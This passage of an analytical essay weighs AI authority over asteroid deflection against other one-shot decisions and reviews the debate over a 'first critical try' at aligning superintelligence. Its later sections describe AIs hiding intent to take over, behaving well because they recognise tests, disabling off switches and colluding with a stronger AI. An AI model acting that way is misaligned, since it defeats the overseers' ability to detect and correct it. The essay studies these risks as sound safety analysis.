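When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. If two AIs are each wrong one time in 100, a correlation of 0.26 means they are both wrong about once in 370 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. That is still an improvement on a single AI. But the models in the study were wrong far more often than one time in 100, so the correlation could be different for more reliable ones. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

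Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

Forecasting is probably the closest comparison to asteroid decisions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the typical correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3. The real gap between models and people may be smaller, because an event that surprises everyone makes everyone's errors look alike, and the human range comes from other research.

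A real check on an AI's advice therefore needs a different method or different data, such as another centre's physics program or an analyst who hasn't seen the advice. Even then, two good methods will give the same wrong answer if both use the same wrong measurement of the asteroid's mass.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that takes little effort and works when nobody knows the right answer. Officials could ask each AI separately whether launching now is safer than waiting, and whether waiting is safer than launching now. An AI that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. In the study, this kind of test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't catch an AI whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

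Decision-makers should keep a written record of disagreement even when the majority is large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the correct minority answers were surely luck, and there was no way to tell in advance which answers were correct. A record of dissent is therefore useful only if someone has to answer the objection before the launch.

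Publishing the data would let outsiders make such objections. Byers and colleagues note that countries can share observations even if they refuse to cooperate on anything else, and that one country can do so without waiting for others. But outsiders can't repeat a measurement that only one spacecraft could make, and governments won't publish the design of a nuclear device.

### A rule agreed in advance

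Governments could agree on a rule for when to launch before any asteroid threatens them, and have a machine carry it out. In 2009 the Association of Space Explorers, a group of people who have flown in space, sent the United Nations a plan for organising such decisions. According to SpaceRef, the plan recommended a warning network, a group to plan missions and an international group to oversee any deflection. The UN approved the first two in 2013, as IAWN and SMPAG, but no organisation has taken on the third role.

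Satellites already follow rules of this kind. Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* that Starlink satellites made 50,000 manoeuvres in six months of 2024, and that some operators now run collision-avoidance software on the satellites themselves. A typical rule is to wait until a set time before the closest approach, then move if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 100,000.

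The great advantage of such a rule is that nobody can delay or bargain once it is known where the asteroid might hit. The rule would prevent a country in the risk corridor from demanding a different deflection route in return for its support, or a country outside it from abandoning the effort.

But satellite operators can adjust their rule after thousands of encounters, while an asteroid rule might be used for real only once. Suppose governments used the invented example to set a fixed threshold of $10.7 billion in damage for an early launch. If waiting would lower the chance of success only from 90% to 80%, the correct threshold would be $32 billion, and governments following the rule would launch too early whenever the damage fell between those two figures. They could avoid this particular mistake by agreeing on the formula and the values in it, and letting the threshold vary with the asteroid.

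Kuhl and colleagues make a related criticism, that fixed rules for satellites take too little account of future information. They propose a planner that weighs the benefit of waiting, and one version guarantees the same risk as a fixed rule. An asteroid rule could work similarly, with governments setting the maximum risk and software choosing the date.

A formula can't cover a case that its writers didn't imagine, such as the possibility that asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Moon. Governments could include a way to suspend the formula, but then a country that disliked the result would try to use it, and governments would be bargaining again.

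If the rule is precise, a short program can apply it, and engineers can check every line. An AI's judgement is needed only if the rule is vague, in which case governments haven't really settled the decision in advance.

An automatic rule would probably do the most good earlier, when someone has to pay for the spacecraft. A law could release money for design when the impact probability passes 1%, and for construction when it passes 10%. This would address the fear in the 2024 exercise that Congress would wait for certainty, and it would need no AI. The rule could be expensive, though an unneeded spacecraft is much easier to accept than a mistaken strike. If agencies finished an $800 million spacecraft every time the probability reached 10%, they would spend about $8 billion for each one that turned out to be necessary, but they could stop work whenever the probability fell.

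### Proposals for governing AI in space

The most relevant existing proposals come from Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023) in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*. They warn that an untested autonomous planetary defense system could misjudge a threat or mishandle a deflection and kill large numbers of people. They want designers to set the level of human oversight separately for each use. Oversight would decrease as a system proved reliable and increase when the system faced a new kind of choice or a moral dilemma. Where mistakes could be lethal, they would require people to always stay substantially involved.

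This fits the table fairly well. Testing can justify giving an AI more independence in steering, but every real launch would be a new kind of choice and probably a moral dilemma too.

Some of their other proposals suit asteroids less well. They recommend kill switches, and fail-safes that make an AI fall back on a cautious rule or ask a person for guidance. Neither helps much when nobody has decided whether striking or holding back is the cautious option. They also propose decision logs, a registry of approved AI systems with independent audits, and an expert AI review board to advise the UN's space committee. These would all be useful for an AI adviser, but none would settle who may order a launch. Richards and colleagues themselves say human oversight is no "silver bullet".

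### The case for more authority, and for less

The strongest case for giving an AI more authority is an emergency that nobody planned for. Suppose an asteroid breaks up shortly before the last launch date, and its largest piece will hit a city if nothing is done. The agreed rule doesn't cover fragments, and governments are deadlocked. A short program couldn't handle this, but a capable AI could work out a new plan in hours. Neither people nor AI have a record of making such decisions well, so it would be unfair to demand proof only from the AI.

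This is a serious argument, but test results are also least useful for predicting how the AI would behave in this situation. A level 3 launch seems defensible only if an impact is nearly certain, the deflector isn't nuclear, the mission puts no new country in danger, and governments agreed beforehand to allow it. Even then, a person should be able to stop it.

Conversely, one could argue that even level 2 is too much. An AI that recommends also chooses which options officials see, and tired officials may accept its first choice. If advisers in Washington, Beijing and Brussels consult similar models, their governments may mistake the advisers' agreement for independent confirmation. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases and found no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out, and its forecasters were unusually skilled.

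At least one team in each government should reach its recommendation without AI. If this takes a few extra months, the delay would make little difference to the push needed to deflect an asteroid with ten years' warning. Banning AI advice altogether would probably go too far, because people working without it might miss a better launch date or a spacecraft they could redirect.

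## Do the lessons carry over to other one-shot decisions?

Lessons about preparing for a decision mostly carry over, but lessons about making it slowly and in public often don't. Deflecting an asteroid is in several ways an easier decision than other one-shot decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons on warning, cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, releasing a gene drive, or deploying an AI that nobody could recall.

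### Four other decisions

Launching on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, missiles can reach the United States in 30 minutes from the other side of the planet, or in 15 from submarines closer by. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that a president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. It also cites Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who said that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after an order for an immediate response, and that nobody could reverse the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

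To cool the planet, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar and cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Researchers at Harvard planned a small outdoor experiment but abandoned it in 2024 without releasing any particles.

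A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a population because carriers pass it to nearly all of their offspring, instead of the usual half. Researchers at Imperial College London reported in 2018 that one had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Nobody appears to have released one in the wild.

The AI case, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is hypothetical. It involves a superintelligence (an AI better than any human at almost every mental task) that could defeat any attempt to switch it off or change its goals.

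| Decision | Warning time | Does an opponent adapt? | How well is the science known? | Is a small trial possible? | Can outsiders check the data? | Is doing nothing safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflect an asteroid | Usually years | No | Orbits very well, the push less well | Yes, on a harmless asteroid | Mostly | Not if it will hit |
| Launch nuclear weapons on warning | 15 to 30 minutes | Yes | Missiles well, the enemy's intentions poorly | No | No | Yes if the alarm is false |
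| Cool the planet | Decades | The climate doesn't, but governments do | Average cooling fairly well, local rainfall poorly | Of the equipment, but hardly of the climate's response | Mostly | No, warming continues |
| Release a gene drive | No fixed deadline | Yes, through evolution | Inheritance well, ecosystems poorly | In cages; outdoors it might spread | Partly | No, malaria keeps killing |
| Deploy an AI that nobody can recall | Unknown | Possibly, the AI itself | Poorly | Only on weaker AIs | Mostly not | Probably, unless somebody else deploys one |

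### The differences that matter

Checking a decision takes a larger share of the available time when the deadline is short. The ten weeks that space agencies spent on recommendations in the 2024 exercise would use about 2% of a ten-year warning, while a three-minute phone call would use 30% of the ten minutes a president has to decide.

Watching an asteroid doesn't change its orbit, but an opponent who adapts can make good evidence misleading. A military enemy can jam sensors or stage a feint, mosquitoes can evolve resistance to a gene drive, and an AI might behave well because it recognises a test.

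Missile warning is also more secretive than planetary defense. Anyone with a good enough telescope can measure an asteroid, but outsiders know the US military's rules for missile warning only in part. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) relies on a redacted copy released under a freedom of information request. Hayes reports that the regional warning doctrine allows some possible false warnings to gain more time to raise the alert.

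It also matters whether anyone can tell afterwards what the decision did. Astronomers could soon measure whether a deflection had worked. But if a country suffered a drought two years after somebody began cooling the planet with particles, scientists might never establish whether the particles had caused it. The country might still demand compensation or try to stop the programme, and stopping suddenly after decades could bring back most of the warming it had offset within a decade or two. Both the cooling and a slow push on an asteroid are easy to stop at first but become more dangerous to stop later.

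### What carries over

Gathering information first is good advice in all five cases, though the harm from delay varies. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so five more years of research on cooling the planet would allow about 0.1°C of extra warming. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so waiting a year to release a gene drive against it could lead to many more deaths if the drive would have worked.

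Even in a nuclear alert, a few more minutes might reveal a false alarm. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes two views on whether a president should have the option to launch promptly. Some argue that removing the option would be safer because the president would have to wait for better information. Others see nothing inherently dangerous in it, because a president can already choose to delay. But a president who is free to wait may be unlikely to do so, especially if advisers say the missiles on the ground are about to be destroyed.

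Independent measurements are also valuable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that the US military requires two different sources, usually satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates. Suppose each source produces one serious false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the alarms are unrelated, they will overlap only about once in 26,000 years. Likewise, if only one spacecraft has measured an asteroid's mass, agencies should look for a second way to estimate the mass before striking the asteroid.

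Testing parts separately works well for gene drives. Biologists can put a drive's two main components in different places in the genome, so that only one of them gets the inheritance advantage and the drive eventually fades out. A field trial of such a "split" drive can't spread indefinitely. A full drive is much harder to contain. In an idealised population, an offspring lacks the drive only if both parents passed on an ordinary copy of the gene, so:

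ordinary share in the next generation = (ordinary share now)²

If 1% of the copies carry the drive at first, 72% carry it after seven generations and more than 99% after nine. This assumes that the drive works perfectly and doesn't harm its carriers. Real drives would spread more slowly, but even a small release could spread widely.

The parts of a plan to cool the planet are much harder to test. Engineers can test sprayers and see how particles clump together, but the climate's response is difficult to measure on a small scale. If average temperature naturally varies by about 0.1°C from year to year, scientists would need about 100 years of measurements to detect a cooling of 0.02°C with reasonable confidence. A cooling of 0.2°C might be detectable in one year, but that is two-fifths of Pinatubo's effect, which most people would consider too large for a small trial.

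Separating the power to advise from the power to act also carries over. Nuclear-armed states can let software analyse warnings while a person keeps control of the launch, as Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. This separation is weaker in practice if the person has no time to question the software. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false alarm from an AI could be devastating because neural networks' conclusions are so hard to explain.

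Developers of an AI that nobody can recall have to build this separation before deployment, and it has to hold even if the AI tries to remove it. This is much harder than giving two organisations different keys to a spacecraft.

### What doesn't

A published rule for launching is a good idea for asteroids but could be dangerous with an intelligent opponent. If governments announce that they will build a deflector at an impact probability of 10%, the asteroid won't change course in response. If a nuclear power announced exactly which sensor readings would trigger a launch, an enemy could attack in a way that avoided them, and a third party could try to fake them. Similarly, an AI that knew which behaviour would stop its deployment could avoid that behaviour until after deployment.

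The ability to call off a strike after launch doesn't carry over to nuclear missiles either. A deflector can fly towards an asteroid for months while astronomers collect more data, but nobody can delay a missile already in the air to check the decision. A released gene drive has the same problem. Biologists might release another drive to counteract it, but that release would also be irreversible.

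Advance agreement is also easier for asteroids than for gene drives, because governments don't know which country an asteroid will threaten, but they do know where the mosquitoes live. Even a careful series of small trials depends on the consent of local people. In August 2025, Burkina Faso ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop work there, soon after the group released modified mosquitoes that didn't carry a gene drive.

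The case for waiting may also be stronger with superintelligence than with an asteroid. Asteroid officials sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence because the asteroid will arrive whether or not they are ready, while a superintelligence will exist only if somebody builds it. In the earlier invented example, waiting cut a mission's chance of success from 90% to 60%. Waiting to build a superintelligence could instead raise the chance of success if researchers keep learning how to control AI.

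Rivalry is the main reason the lessons might not carry over to deploying superintelligence. A company may believe that a less careful competitor will deploy first. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, considers it reasonable enough for a company to keep working on superintelligence while others do, but favours conditional commitments, in which each company promises to stop if the others do (review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Such commitments could give companies more time to decide, whereas no agreement can delay an asteroid.

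### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first superintelligence must be aligned, meaning that it reliably does useful work without causing a catastrophe. The argument has five steps:

1. While AIs are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, engineers can learn from failures.
2. Once an AI is strong enough to do both, a serious failure leaves nobody able to try again.
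3. A weak AI has no realistic chance of taking over, while a strong one does, so safe tests can't fully reproduce the situation that matters.
4. Engineers' methods must therefore work in that situation without having been tested there.
5. Engineers sometimes manage this with a well-understood technology, but nobody understands AI well enough.

Adler quotes the book's fourth step: "They need to work after the gap, on the first try." Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They think alignment is possible in principle, and that people could solve it through trial and error if mistakes were survivable.

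The third step matters most. In online notes to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by first putting him in charge of a town in name only. He might behave well because the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out. If he commanded a real army, he would have options he didn't have during the test.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws on space missions, including Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine was about to restart. NASA understood the relevant physics very well, but no ground test had reproduced those 11 months. This is a useful warning for planetary defense, since a deflector might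 also have to coast for months before its most important manoeuvre.

The other example is the Viking 1 lander, which could accept software updates from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to help the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Commenters on the essay object that more careful checking on Earth could have prevented this. They are probably right, but the example still shows that a mistake can disable the system for correcting mistakes. An off switch for an AI might fail in the same way, or the AI might disable it.

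### Would there be more than one chance?

The main reply is that dangerous AI won't appear all at once. Barak (2025) argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that AI abilities have grown continuously and that people will give AIs responsibility gradually. An AI that tends to deceive its developers would probably cause smaller accidents long before it could cause a catastrophe. Society would also be using AI to defend itself and to study the problem. Barak thinks that if it still ended badly, people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

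In a related criticism, Collier (2025) argues in *More Was Possible* that the claim of a single chance makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends such a leap. If progress is continuous, researchers can learn something about later systems from today's. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

Yudkowsky seems to be right that a gradual increase in ability could still end with an AI that is able to take over for the first time. *Irretrievability* accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker AIs, and asks whether they will learn enough. But Collier and Barak are right that the speed of progress affects the answer, because slower progress gives researchers more AIs to study and more time to fix the problems they find.

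A simple formula separates the disagreements. Let p be the chance that alignment methods would fail on the first AI able to take over, if nobody had learned from earlier failures. Let r be the share of those failures that would have shown up in weaker AIs, and s the chance that developers would then fix the underlying problem. Then:

chance of a fatal failure = p × (1 − r × s)

Suppose p is 20%. If r and s are both 90%, the chance of a fatal failure is about 4%. If either falls to 50% while the other stays at 90%, the chance rises to 11%. Barak mainly argues that r is high. Yudkowsky and Soares expect r to be low for the failures that matter most, because a capable AI that wanted to take over would have reason to hide this until it could succeed.

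A commenter on Barak's essay gives a case where r would be low even with gradual progress. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their intentions long before they can take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the less capable deceivers, which may differ from the ones that avoid detection. Years could pass before AIs were able to take over, and during that time every test would look reassuring.

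Current evidence is mixed. Claude Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's hacking challenge support Barak, because researchers saw serious misbehaviour long before any AI could take over the world. But newer models seem to recognise tests more often, and if this continues, r could fall as models improve.

The value of s is just as uncertain. Other commenters complain that developers patch individual failures without fixing the causes, and Barak concedes that people might explain failures away. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to catch and correct misaligned models, which could raise both r and s. Adler argues, much as Yudkowsky does, that under such schemes the system for catching a dangerous AI must work the first time it matters. Adler isn't certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but considers even a 1–2% chance of extinction far too high to accept, and by that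 standard the optimistic figure of 4% would still be a reason to stop.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people often get only one chance at things that are very unlikely to go wrong. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries about it. People have also done difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar enough situations. So we can't judge how dangerous a decision is from the number of attempts alone. For AI, Carlsmith thinks the central worry is that practice on weaker systems may not be similar enough to the real attempt.

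Carlsmith also suggests trying to avoid the critical moment by making sure that no single AI ever becomes powerful enough to take over. Defences would have to keep improving, and power would have to stay spread among many people and systems. But people might rely on other AIs to restrain the most capable one, and those AIs might cooperate with it or seek power at about the same time. The shared errors that weaken a vote among several AIs could be a problem here too.

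Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The asteroid comparison can't settle any of them.

### What asteroids add to this argument

DART hit an asteroid on its only attempt, which supports Carlsmith's point that a first try can succeed. But the mission did not involve deception. Its engineers knew exactly what they wanted the software to do, could check their simulator against the spacecraft in flight, and had a target that could not evade the spacecraft. Developers of a superintelligence would not have any of these advantages to the same degree.

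It also shows how much can remain uncertain even under good conditions. Physicists have understood orbits for centuries, yet predictions of DART's effect on Dimorphos's orbit varied about fourfold. If predictions about an asteroid can be that uncertain, people should be cautious about predicting how advanced AI, a new kind of mind, will behave when given power.

The comparison is misleading about how final a failure would be. A commenter on *Irretrievability* argues that an asteroid is more like a time limit than a critical try, because a failed mission may leave time for another. An asteroid of the size agencies are most likely to face could destroy a city, but the survivors could study what went wrong and do better against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a failure with no survivors. Experience with asteroids might therefore make people too willing to accept a first attempt that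 is only probably safe.

A general-purpose AI that recommends when to strike an asteroid could behave differently in a real emergency than in exercises, even if it isn't a superintelligence. Asteroid deflection is a comparatively easy one-shot decision partly because nothing involved can recognise when it is being tested. Giving the decision to such an AI would remove that advantage.
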